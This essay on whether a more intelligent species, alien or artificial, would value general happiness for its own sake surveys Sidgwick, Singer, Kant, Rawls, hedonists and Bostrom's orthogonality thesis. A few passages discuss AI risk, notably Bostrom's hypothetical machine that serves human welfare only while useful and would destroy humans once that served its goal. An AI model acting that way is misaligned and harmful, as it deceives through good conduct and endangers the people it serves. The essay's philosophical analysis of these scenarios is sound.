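# Would a More Intelligent Species Value General Happiness as an End in Itself?

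## What the question asks

Whether a more intelligent species would value general happiness as an end in itself is a question in moral philosophy about how intelligence affects moral concern. General happiness means the happiness of all beings that can feel, with each counted equally regardless of group or species. David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed in the eighteenth century about whether better reasoning brings better motives, and writers on extraterrestrial life and artificial minds have since continued the debate.

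Suppose a species that surpasses humans at every intellectual task meets creatures that can suffer but cannot defend themselves. Is its intelligence a reason to expect it to care about them?

Human beings might be the weaker creatures. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) notes that people have had radio for only about a century, so a civilisation able to reach Earth would probably be older and far stronger, and contact would go the way the visitors wanted. The geographer Jared Diamond, quoted in the paper, fears that they would treat humanity as human beings have treated unfamiliar peoples, chimpanzees and gorillas, which has included killing, dissecting and enslaving them. A more hopeful view is that any species capable of interstellar travel would have learned to respect other forms of life. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011)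 is a paper about competition between advanced species, and its author would like to believe this view but finds the last few thousand years on Earth discouraging.

### Four things the species might value

Treating the weaker creatures well would not by itself show that the species cares about general happiness, because at least four different wishes could motivate that treatment.

A more intelligent species might want its own members to be happy, and those members might enjoy having other creatures around. Baum and colleagues mention the possibility that visitors would keep human beings for entertainment, as people keep sea lions that can balance a ball on their noses. The visitors might feed such captives well, but only because the captives entertained them.

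Or the species might want its community to survive and stay healthy, rather than want its members to be happy. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin defined the "general good" of a social species as the rearing of the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health, and he distinguished this from their general happiness. He thought that welfare and happiness usually coincide, since a contented tribe flourishes better than an unhappy one. But constant fear, for example, might keep a population alert and numerous while making its members miserable.

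A species might also treat others well because they are useful partners, as a trader looks after the people he trades with, or because it hopes for good treatment from someone stronger. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, calls a version of the second motive "recurprocity", in which a powerful being treats weaker ones decently because it hopes its own successors will treat it the same way. He starts from alien visitors, but his subject is artificial minds. He has high confidence in this motive but adds that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles he lists.

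Lastly, the species might want everyone who can feel to be happy, including creatures with nothing to offer it. Only this wish is a concern for general happiness. It requires impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, but not treating everyone alike. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a mild headache is impartial, and so is a species that gives less weight to a creature's pain because the creature feels it only faintly. Impartiality rules out giving less weight to an equally bad pain because the sufferer belongs to another species. A species that gave human agony a hundredth of the weight it gave its own would care a little about human beings for their own sakes, but it would not value general happiness in the full sense.

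A species could also be impartial without valuing happiness. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation "universalist" if it values something equally wherever it occurs, and that could be life, ecosystems, knowledge or beauty instead of happiness. Concern for general happiness would not guarantee human safety either. A universalist civilisation might calculate that it could produce more of what it values by destroying humanity and using Earth's resources for other lives. Whether a more intelligent species would value general happiness is therefore a separate question from whether it would be good for humans.

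The four wishes can produce the same conduct for years. Suppose the travellers settle near the weaker creatures, who grow a moss that the settlers use as a medicine, and a painful disease breaks out among the growers. The settlers cure it. If they care only about their own happiness, they do so because the growers' cries upset them. If they care about the health of their community, it is because they need the moss and might catch the disease. If they value cooperation, they are looking after a trading partner, and if they value general happiness, they want the growers' pain to stop. Years later the disease returns, but by then the settlers have learned to make the medicine themselves, become immune and moved out of earshot. Now only a wish for general happiness gives them a reason to cure it.

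People on Earth also protect the same thing for different reasons. Baum and colleagues call it conservationism when people protect an ecosystem for their own benefit and preservationism when they do it for the ecosystem's benefit. Someone who saw only a fence around a forest could not tell which motive its builder had.

### Final and instrumental ends

The settlers in the example differ in their final ends. An agent wants a final end for its own sake and an instrumental end only because it helps to bring about something else. A man with toothache wants the pain to stop for its own sake. He wants a dentist's appointment because it will stop the pain, so he cancels the appointment if the pain goes away overnight.

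Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a large-scale example of such a cancellation, imagining an artificial mind whose only final end is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might promote human welfare as long as that helped it calculate more decimals, but it would destroy human beings as soon as it expected to calculate more by doing so. Its earlier good conduct would have been real, but people could have learned very little from it about what the machine wanted.

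An agent can value the same thing both as an end and as a means. The essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* gives the example of not having a headache, which a person can value for its own sake and because it helps them do other things. Similarly, a species might benefit from having happy neighbours and also value their happiness for its own sake. The essay also says that happiness could be the most important thing people want without being the only thing. A "yes" to the question therefore doesn't require the species to accept hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. The species could value general happiness as a final end and also want knowledge and beauty for their own sakes.

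Final ends can also change. Bostrom gives the example of a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, foreseeing that he will come to value the child for its own sake. Similarly, a species that first helped its neighbours for profit might come to care about them, so its motives at first contact would not show what it valued a thousand years later.

### Two senses of intelligence

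In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at learning, predicting and choosing means to ends. Bostrom uses the word in roughly this way. A chess program is intelligent in this sense, within its small domain, because it finds strong moves without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contrast this with a wider sense that includes the ability to step back from a goal and judge it. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The chess game is the better illustration, because the adult has stopped trying to win, while the general is still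 choosing a means to victory. Müller and Cannon use the distinction to attack a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival, which they think needs both senses at once. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defends that argument against them.

A wide enough definition of intelligence settles the question in advance. If intelligence requires judging ends correctly, and general happiness is a correct end, then every intelligent species recognises it by definition. But we still wouldn't know how a species of brilliant engineers is likely to behave. The harder and more useful question is whether a species that became better at predicting and planning would also come to want different things, and whether general happiness would be one of them. Even a species able to reflect on its ends could examine them carefully and then keep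 them.

### Could, probably would, and ought to

Some people expect an intelligent species to care about general happiness because it would discover that it ought to. This expectation usually rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Suppose a society's members all enjoy watching captives in pain and see nothing wrong with it. A moral realist can say that the practice is still wrong, just as the Earth went round the Sun when everyone believed otherwise. Someone who rejects moral realism can hate the practice and fight it, but does not think the society has overlooked a fact.

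Moral realism alone does not imply that a more intelligent species would value general happiness for its own sake. The true moral claims might be about honour or loyalty rather than general happiness. The species might never discover them, or it might discover them and remain unmoved. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but he replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

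Three claims about an intelligent species are easy to confuse: that it could lack concern for general happiness, that it probably would, and that it would be mistaken if it did.

One coherent example is enough to show that a more intelligent species could fail to value general happiness as an end in itself. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with more or less any final end. He adds in a note that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a very intelligent agent a chosen end might be hard in practice.

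A claim about what is probable needs much more support than a claim about what is possible, because it depends on how intelligent species arise and which of them last. If ninety out of a hundred starfaring species valued general happiness, an intelligent species could lack this value, but any given one of the hundred would probably have it. Nobody has such a sample, though Baum and colleagues offer some ground for optimism by suggesting that aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, so those old enough to explore the galaxy may have left aggression behind. This is a reason to expect restraint, but a species that cared only about its own survival might learn restraint too. The argument also does not show that intelligence makes species kinder, because self-destruction would have removed the aggressive ones. Van Belle has low confidence in the idea that moral qualities grow stronger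 as beings become more conscious, and he declines to assume that intelligence, consciousness and morality rise together.

A species may also have no single set of values. Humans disagree about ethics, and Baum and colleagues note that another species might be just as divided. Anyone predicting what a species would value would have to specify whether the prediction concerns most of its members or only those who make the decisions.

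Whether a species would be right to value general happiness is an ethical question, which we couldn't answer by counting the species that do. A person could believe that almost every intelligent species ignores general happiness and is wrong to do so, or expect almost all of them to value it but consider this no more correct than a fondness for music. Darwin drew a related distinction between how conduct is judged and what motivates it when he wrote that the "greatest happiness principle" is better described as the standard of conduct than as its motive.

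### Who answers yes and who answers no

Those who answer yes have different reasons. Some think that reasoning itself leads a mind towards impartiality. Others think that any creature that feels pleasure can tell from the feeling that pleasure is good, whoever has it. The economist Scott Sumner thinks that more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical. The blog post *further thoughts on ai ethics* (2025) explains that he follows the philosopher Richard Rorty in rejecting standard moral realism, so his view does not rely on it.

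Darwin and Bostrom both give reasons to answer no. Darwin thought that a species' sense of right and wrong depends on its social instincts, so people reared exactly like hive-bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers. But he also thought that human sympathy had gradually widened towards all sentient beings, which gives some reason to answer yes. Bostrom thinks that intelligence can serve whatever ends an agent already has.

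The disagreement is about where final ends come from, and in particular whether thinking or experience can give a creature an end that its nature did not already contain. Müller and Cannon trace this dispute to Kant and Hume. Kant held that greater rationality brings both a better grasp of what is moral and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denied this.

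## The argument that reasoning leads to concern for everyone's happiness

If thinking can give a creature a new final end, some argument should lead from premises any thoughtful creature would accept to a concern for everyone's happiness. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick offered one in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought a few moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who understands them clearly can see they are true without deriving them from something else. He considered them as self-evident as the mathematical axiom that equals added to equals make equals. But "I ought to keep my promises" was not self-evident, he thought, because even if it is true, it needs a justification.

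An example helps show what each of his principles requires. An agent can secure either 10 units of happiness for itself or 15 for a stranger, but not both. The choice affects nobody else, and the stranger can never return the favour.

### Sidgwick's axioms

The axiom of justice forbids double standards. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it is also wrong for A to treat B that way, unless there is some difference between them or their situations beyond their being different people. An agent who keeps the 10 units must therefore accept that the stranger could have done the same in its place. Either keeping or giving can be consistent with the axiom. Sidgwick conceded that the axiom gives incomplete guidance, and that its main effect is to put the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain of if they did it to him.

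According to the axiom of prudence, happiness does not matter less merely because it comes later. A person may still prefer a pleasure today because a later one is less certain, but if the agent could have 10 units today or 15 next year with equal certainty, it should wait. The axiom compares moments within one life, so by itself it doesn't settle whether the agent should help the stranger. To conclude that it should keep the 10 units instead of helping the stranger, the agent must also assume rational egoism, the view that its own happiness is the only thing it has reason to pursue.

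Sidgwick reached the axiom of benevolence by comparing lives as a prudent person compares moments. Just as a person's good on the whole combines the good of every moment in her life, universal good combines the good of every being that can feel. He claimed as self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", a view that considers every life and is not any one individual's. He also thought it evident that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it. He deduced from these two claims that each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where the other's good is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

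So the agent ought to give the stranger the 15 units. If its help would succeed only half the time, the stranger would gain 7.5 units on average, and the agent should keep its 10. The two choices are equally good when the chance of success is two-thirds.

John Stuart Mill's argument for the same conclusion shows why Sidgwick needed this axiom. Mill had argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick pointed out that many desires, each for a different person's happiness, do not add up to a desire for everyone's happiness. Every member of a species could want to be happy without any of them wanting everyone to be happy.

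The axioms don't specify what is good, so a species could accept all three and still reject the further step of identifying the good with happiness. Sidgwick supported this step less directly than the axioms. He asked his readers to consider calmly whether knowledge, beauty or freedom would be worth having if they never made any conscious being happier, and he thought they would say no. He also claimed that ordinary people praise these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, but he admitted that this could not settle the matter, since some cultivated people value knowledge and art for their own sake. Finally, he argued that anyone who recognises several ultimate goods needs a common standard for weighing them, and he could find none except happiness.

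### Singer's escalator

Sidgwick described what a reasoner would see on reflection. In *The Expanding Circle*, Peter Singer (1981) added an account of how creatures might come to reason this way. It begins with social animals that help their relatives and return favours. Once such animals can talk, they can ask one another to justify what they do.

Singer imagines a member of a tribe who takes nuts that someone else has gathered, but objects when anyone takes hers. The others will ask why the two cases differ, and "because I benefit" will not satisfy them. A warrior might claim a bigger share because of his prowess in battle. He then has to allow the same share to any equally good warrior, and accept less when his own skill fades. His motive may be purely selfish, but he has started to use reasons that apply to other people. Singer calls the example artificial, because early societies probably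 followed custom more often than they questioned it, and he admits that this part of his story lacks hard evidence.

Singer compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Thomas Hobbes, the story goes, once opened Euclid at a theorem he swore was impossible. He traced the proof back through earlier theorems to axioms he could not reject, and so had to accept the conclusion. Reasoning can also lead a whole species to conclusions it did not expect. Our ancestors probably learned to count because it was useful, with no idea that it would lead to square roots and calculus. Natural selection explains why they could count, but explaining the later mathematics also requires the logic of numbers. Singer thinks that people who began giving reasons to win disputes about nuts may likewise have become committed to conclusions they never wanted.

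Singer considers the objection that reasoning need not extend concern beyond the tribe, because a tribe needs only reasons that its own members accept and will often do better by ignoring everyone else. He answers that a person who has rejected "because it benefits me" as a justification cannot consistently accept "because it benefits my society", since each favours a party merely because it is one's own. The same argument applies to nations, races and species, so he considers them all arbitrary limits on concern. He thinks the ability to feel is not an arbitrary limit. If we imagine being a mountain that someone is quarrying, we find nothing that matters to the mountain, so giving its interests equal weight would change nothing.

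He also expects that wherever there are rational, social beings, even in a remote galaxy, their standards of conduct will tend towards impartiality, though the forces holding the tendency back might be much stronger or weaker than ours. The word "social" matters because his account starts with creatures who have to answer to one another, and a species of highly intelligent solitary hunters might never have had to.

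The argument against arbitrary stopping points depends on why the reasoner rejected "because it benefits me". If she rejected it only because her listeners would never accept it, she has no similar reason to reject "because it benefits my society" when all her listeners belong to that society. If she rejected it because she thinks nobody matters more than anyone else, she does have to extend her concern beyond her society, but she already believed most of what the argument was supposed to show. A person can also favour her own group without a double standard. A general who thinks that his soldiers are right to defend their country, and that the enemy's soldiers are right to defend theirs, does not contradict himself.

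### The consistent egoist

The same is true of an individual who holds that everyone should pursue their own happiness. This egoist keeps the 10 units and agrees that the stranger, in the same position, should also keep them. The rule applies equally to everyone, so it satisfies the axiom of justice. It also satisfies the axiom of prudence, since the egoist can plan for the whole of its life, and conflicts only with the axiom of benevolence.

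Singer accepts that this form of egoism is disinterested and free of contradiction, and that someone could hold it unmoved by any objection. But he asks why a group of rational beings would adopt a rule that ignores what happens to them all. The numbers show what he means. Suppose that the stranger faces the same choice about the agent, so that each can keep 10 units or give the other 15. The agent's own happiness then depends on both choices:

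| | The stranger keeps | The stranger gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps | 10 | 25 |
| The agent gives | 0 | 15 |

If both follow egoism they get 10 each, and if both give they get 15 each. A group choosing one rule for all its members would therefore choose giving. But whatever the stranger does, the agent does better by keeping. Singer says he is asking how "we" might choose a morality for the group, and that what is rational for one individual is a different question.

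A group could also choose the rule of giving for purely selfish reasons, since every member gains from it. The bargain would exclude creatures with nothing to give back, as the moss growers were excluded after the settlers stopped needing their medicine. The table therefore shows why intelligent egoists would cooperate, but gives them no reason to want everyone who can feel to be happy.

### The dualism of practical reason

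Sidgwick saw that he could not argue a consistent egoist out of his position. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, Sidgwick can reply that the egoist's happiness is no more important a part of universal good than the equal happiness of anyone else. But a more careful egoist says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him. He has made no claim about universal good, so Sidgwick's reply does not apply. Sidgwick thought that the difference between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and did not see how anyone could prove that it should not be fundamental in deciding what to aim at.

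Sidgwick did argue that if egoists may ask why they should give up their own happiness for someone else's, they may also be asked why they should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. This is harder to answer for anyone who agrees with Hume that the self is only a connected series of feelings, because it is then unclear why one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. Sidgwick did not press the point, because on the common-sense view people need no reason to look after themselves. An egoist who accepted the argument might start living for the moment instead of caring about everyone.

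Sidgwick concluded that both principles are rational. It is reasonable to give the stranger the 15 units, but it is also unreasonable to sacrifice one's own happiness. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick held that morality could be completely rational only if someone showed that the two principles never really conflict. A God who repaid generous people with more than they gave up would remove the conflict, and so would a conscience that made giving pleasant enough. But Sidgwick recognised that promising such rewards would lead an egoist to want general happiness only as a means to his own.

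G. E. Moore thought Sidgwick had given up too easily. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complained that Sidgwick never defined what it means for something to be the ultimate rational end "for himself". If the agent's 10 units are simply good, everybody has a reason to promote them, and a stronger reason to promote the stranger's 15. Moore's complaint works against an egoist who talks about what is good, but an egoist can instead say that everyone should pursue their own happiness. This rule has the same form as "everyone should look after their own children", which is easy to understand even though it gives each parent a different aim.

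### An attempt to close the gap

More than a century later, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) tried to finish Sidgwick's argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They used a debunking argument, which is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves and their relatives, so human beings would find self-interest compelling whether or not egoism were true. Selection would not have favoured equal concern for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people grasp the principle of benevolence through reason, which evolved because it is useful in general but can also discover truths with no survival value, as it has in mathematics. If egoism is discredited and benevolence is not, the dualism disappears. Hauskeller (2015) notes in *Lazari-Radek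 and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that they aim to defend one particular ethical judgement. Singer had changed his position since 1981, when he found the idea of moral truths independent of living creatures mysterious.

Roger Crisp, who introduced an online discussion of their paper when it appeared, objects in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025) that egoism is at least as safe from the debunking argument as benevolence is. We would expect natural selection to produce creatures who care about themselves and their relatives, but pure egoism values relatives only as a means. Crisp adds that a belief can be both useful and justified, as the belief that 7 + 5 = 12 is.

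Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and impartiality* that the debunking argument would also undermine benevolence. Creatures that hated injury were more likely to survive, so evolution can explain the conviction that suffering is bad just as well as it explains partiality. If the explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits that conviction, which utilitarians need. If the conviction can be defended, the argument against partiality fails.

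Despite his objection, Crisp now leans towards benevolence and away from egoism, for a different reason. He imagines travelling to two planets. The rational beings on one are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason, while those on the other are entirely unselfish and put no weight on whose good is at stake. He finds the rationality of the wasteful beings more doubtful. That seems right, but the comparison shows only that unselfishness can be rational. Testing whether intelligence leads away from selfishness would require a third planet, whose inhabitants each keep the 10 units.

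Crisp also thinks that egoism depends more heavily than benevolence on the ordinary idea of a lasting self. Derek Parfit wrote that after he gave up that idea, the difference between his life and other people's seemed smaller. Yet Crisp allows that an egoist who thinks of himself as a series of experiences can still try to make that series go as well as possible. A more radical view, close to Buddhism, holds that there are only moments of consciousness and no selves. This makes egoism hard to state, but it also casts doubt on the idea of an agent with reasons to act. The claim that a world with more well-being would be better survives, but there may be nobody to adopt that well-being as an end.

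De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore do not show that reasoning leads to concern for everyone's happiness. Even if their argument worked, it would show only that humans should not trust their sense that egoism is reasonable. Egoism could still be true, and a species with a different evolutionary history might find it convincing for other reasons. An agent that wants the 10 units but has no opinion about whether wanting them is rational holds no belief that the argument could discredit.

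### Respect and fair rules

Even a species that had left egoism behind might not care about the total amount of happiness. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that impartial reasoning requires us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow, and never to treat a person merely as a means. These requirements apply to everyone equally, but neither involves adding up happiness.

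Two trolley problems, which Singer discusses in a 2011 afterword, illustrate the difference. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case you can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people say you should. In the other you can stop it only by pushing a stranger with a heavy backpack off a footbridge, and most people say you should not. In both cases acting kills one person and saves five, so someone who counts only happiness has no obvious reason to treat them differently. A Kantian can say that pushing the stranger uses him as a tool. Singer observes that whenever philosophers proposed a principle to justify the distinction, someone found another variant of the problem that the principle did not fit.

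John Rawls developed a related objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Suppose one rule gives two strangers 10 units each and another gives 25 to one and nothing to the other. Rawls thought people choosing the basic rules of a society would protect whoever ends up worst off, here by choosing 10 each. The economist John Harsanyi thought someone with an equal chance of being either stranger should choose the unequal rule, because it gives 12.5 units on average. Neither chooser can favour himself, so impartiality alone does not decide between the two rules.

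Rawls traced the disagreement to Sidgwick's step from weighing moments within one life to weighing different people's lives. A person who endures a bad year for the sake of a better decade gets something in return, but the other person's 25 units do not repay the stranger who receives nothing. Singer takes the same step when he explains how to decide whether to dine with three friends or visit a sick father. He imagines living each of their lives in turn, as well as his own, and asks which series of lives he would prefer. In such a series, the person who loses in one life gains in another, but in reality the losses and gains go to different people.

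Utilitarians reply that rights and rules need a further basis. Sidgwick argued that rules about truth and justice have exceptions, are often vague, and can conflict. He concluded that we need a higher principle to settle hard cases, and that general happiness provides one. Singer asks anyone who proposes an independent right where it comes from. If people value the right because it serves everyone's interests, he argues, then equal concern for interests is the real principle. If they merely prefer it, their preference should count along with everyone else's. If they hold that it is a moral truth whatever anyone wants, they must explain what such a truth is and how it gives anyone a reason to act.

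This reply works against someone who insists on a list of rules. It is weaker against Kant, who based respect for persons on what it is to be a rational agent, not on a preference or a strange fact about the universe. Singer's second answer also assumes what he is trying to prove, because weighing a moral conviction equally against other preferences already applies his principle. A Kantian could ask where that principle comes from, and Singer would have to say more than that rational beings can see their interests as one set among many. They could conclude from this that they must not use one another, without concluding that they should maximise a total.

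A species of Kantians might still treat many creatures badly. Kant thought that we have direct duties only to rational beings, so on his view the settlers could not enslave growers who reason, but would owe nothing directly to an animal that can suffer and cannot reason. Some later Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, extend direct duties to animals. Without such an extension, impartial respect covers fewer beings than concern for general happiness does.

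Crisp makes a more modest claim that Kantians could accept. If two options involve exactly the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose that one. General happiness would then be one final end among others, and rights or loyalty could outweigh it. This is the most plausible form of the argument from reason, and it would be enough for a "yes" if intelligent beings generally accepted it and came to care about general happiness as a result. But the comparison involves no sacrifice by the chooser. A thoughtful egoist could agree that giving a stranger 15 units of happiness is better than giving the same stranger 10, and still choose 10 for itself over 15 for the stranger.

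If reasoning led every capable mind to the same final end, we might expect moral philosophers to be moving towards agreement. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian and utilitarian ethics converge, but not on act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce the best total result. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, however, defend that view in *The Point of View of the Universe*. Crisp thinks agreement about what we ought to do looks as distant now as it did a century ago, and that philosophers who respect their opponents should suspend judgement.

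## The argument that any mind that feels pleasure can see it is good

Sidgwick used his axioms to weigh one life against another, and had to argue separately that happiness is what should be weighed. Some hedonists start with the value of pleasure instead. They think a creature learns that pleasure is good by feeling it, and then needs only to notice that other creatures' pleasure is the same sort of thing. On this view, a species could come to value everyone's happiness without being skilled at moral philosophy, if its members had feelings and thought clearly about them.

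The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a view of this kind in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She thinks we get the idea of something being good in itself from pleasure, much as we get the idea of red from seeing red. On her view, a scientist listing every quality in human experience would be left, after the colours, sounds and smells, with two qualities that can be described only as "good" and "bad". These words both describe the experiences and evaluate them. A creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still chase some things and avoid others, but it would not know what it is for something to be good in itself.

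Rawlette holds that pleasure is good in itself by definition. Moore objected to such definitions because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. We can sensibly ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good, because a disposition to enjoy torture does enormous harm. But she thinks someone who claimed that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves, in every way, could not be talking about what the rest of us call pleasure.

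Neil Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* starts from moral disagreement. One example is the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as part of a happy ending. When two cultures contradict each other about morality, at least one of them is wrong. Sinhababu argues that history contains so many of these contradictions that the usual ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, and that we should keep only beliefs from a source we have separate grounds to trust. The one he finds is phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and Sinhababu thinks she can tell in the same way that her pleasure is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something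 pleasant and is convinced again.

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. People could check the telescope against distant objects on Earth, which gave them a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Introspection has a similarly good record on things like the loudness of sounds, so he trusts it about pleasure. He knows of no other source of moral belief with such a record, so he concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

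The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* applies the idea to artificial minds. Its author expects a machine far more intelligent than any human to reason well about all subjects, including unfamiliar ones, and so to discover that pleasure is worth pursuing, just as it would discover calculus. On this view, even a machine that had wanted only to make paperclips would change its goal once it felt pleasure and realised that pleasure was better. The author is unsure, and gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

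In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A mind that feels pleasure can tell by introspection that its pleasure feels good.
2. Whatever feels good is, to that extent, good in itself.
3. If one creature's pleasure is good in itself, so is an equal pleasure in any other creature.
4. A species more intelligent than ours would feel pleasure, or could find out what pleasure is like.
5. So a more intelligent species could see that everyone's pleasure is good in itself.

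Seeing that pleasure is good would lead the species to want general happiness only if seeing that something is good motivates those who see it. Sinhababu himself thinks that moral belief alone doesn't motivate anyone.

### From "this feels good" to "this is good"

Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, grants that pleasure feels good and that we know this more directly than we know anything about the outside world. He then imagines a conversation with a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters. She agrees that pleasure feels good and that she could hardly be mistaken about it. But she thinks this describes an experience, and sees no reason to infer that anyone ought to bring such experiences about.

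Carlsmith thinks hedonists can answer her in two ways, and that introspection helps with neither. They can hold that goodness is something over and above the feeling, but then introspection reveals only the feeling. If goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, a hot bath would feel exactly as it does now, and we would be just as convinced that the pleasure was good. Or they can hold, with Rawlette, that goodness simply is the pleasant feeling. Introspection would then put us in contact with goodness, but we could not learn from it that goodness and the feeling are the same thing. For that we would need Rawlette's theory of how people acquire the concept of goodness, and we cannot judge by introspection whether that theory is true.

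Sinhababu's telescope analogy has a similar weakness. A telescope that shows ships at sea can also show moons because both send light into it. Loudness and brightness are features of what an experience is like, but the nihilist disputes whether goodness is one too. Introspection's good record on loudness therefore doesn't settle whether it can detect goodness.

Sinhababu answers with a second argument for hedonism. He thinks that to call an event good is to say that it should please every possible being that has moral feelings. He also thinks that feelings represent the world, and are as they should be when they do so accurately. Some representations are accurate because they are the same as what they represent. An accurate quotation repeats the speaker's words, and "vroom vroom" is accurate to the extent that it sounds like a car. If moral feelings work this way, the pleasure in hoping is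 accurate when the thing hoped for is pleasure, and someone who delights in another's suffering makes a mistake, because his feeling is unlike what it represents.

But many representations do not resemble their objects. The word "car" does not sound like a car, and a smoke alarm is accurate when there is a fire, though its noise is nothing like a fire. Sinhababu prefers resemblance because it gives every possible being the same standard, but he assumes from the start that morality must have such a standard. He gives a nihilist who doubts this assumption no reason to think that hope represents things by resembling them, as "vroom vroom" does, rather than without resembling them, as a smoke alarm does.

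Some people also introspect without coming to believe that pleasure is good. In a comment on *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, an online announcement of Sinhababu's essay, MichaelStJules mentions tranquilists, who think that a mind free of suffering and craving lacks nothing and that pleasure would not improve it. Sinhababu can suspect that other beliefs are interfering, as he does when people who feel guilty about sex conclude that sexual pleasure is bad. But he would then need a way to identify the reports that come from introspection alone, other than checking which ones agree with him.

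Kahane thought that if evolutionary explanations discredit our partiality, they also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Sinhababu replies that creatures had to know what they were experiencing to survive, so introspection evolved to be accurate. This is a better defence than de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, but it covers only reports of what pleasure is like. Natural selection would also have favoured creatures that believed their pleasures were worth having, whether or not that was true.

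Rawlette has some evidence that pain is more than a signal. The doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients, who could not feel when they were injuring their hands and feet. The patients ignored the sensors' warnings and went on injuring themselves. When Brand tried a version that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, they preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that a feeling has to be bad in itself to do what pain does. But the patients' behaviour shows only that pain motivates the sufferer when a neutral signal does not, and the nihilist can accept that.

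None of this shows that pleasure isn't good. Carlsmith says he likes pleasure a lot, and he grants that our convictions that pleasure is good and pain is bad are unusually strong. If introspection showed us that pleasure is good as plainly as it shows us that yellow is bright, we could assume that every mind with feelings would agree, but a strong conviction alone doesn't justify that assumption.

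### From my pleasure to anyone's

If a creature does see that its own pleasure is good, Sinhababu thinks it should conclude that everyone's is. A woman looking at a lemon can tell that her experience is bright. She cannot inspect a friend's experience, but if it is exactly like hers, it must be bright too. Likewise, if her friend's pleasure is exactly like hers and hers is good, his is good too. She has to reason this way even about her own pleasures next year, because she cannot introspect them yet.

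If goodness belongs to a feeling as brightness belongs to the experience of yellow, this argument is hard to reject. But a consistent egoist can accept it and still keep 10 units of happiness for himself when he could give a stranger 15. He can agree that the stranger's pleasure would feel just like his own and be good in the same way, and then ask why he should be the one to produce it. Similarly, everyone's experience of yellow is bright, but nobody thinks this gives each of us a reason to show people yellow things.

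Rawlette replies that someone in agony feels that anyone who can help ought to, not only the sufferer. She also points out that children feel pain long before they have any idea of acting for a purpose, so the feeling cannot contain an instruction that only the sufferer should act. But by the same reasoning, it cannot contain an instruction that everyone should act. The adult's sense that others ought to help must come from somewhere else, perhaps from having grown up among people who did. The hedonist still needs something like Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence to get from "the stranger's pleasure is good" to "I should aim at it".

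Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, tries to do without the axiom by treating other creatures' feelings as something an intelligent mind has to know. David Pearce is a philosopher who advocates using biotechnology to end suffering. By "full-spectrum" superintelligence he means a mind that understands what experiences are like from the inside as well as it understands mathematics. Pearce thinks that sociopaths, who know that their victims suffer but do not care, lack some of this understanding. He compares them with people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own cheek when they see someone else's being stroked. He argues that a mind with a perfected form of this ability would feel every creature's pain as its own, and so could not wantonly hurt any of them.

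Pearce therefore sees selfishness as an intellectual failing. He argues that natural selection has left each of us with the illusion that the world centres on us, and that a mind without it would weigh every point of view impartially. On his website, HedWeb, he criticises an online guide to decision theory in which a woman called Jane rationally chooses a hamburger. He considers her irrational because she discounts the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed.

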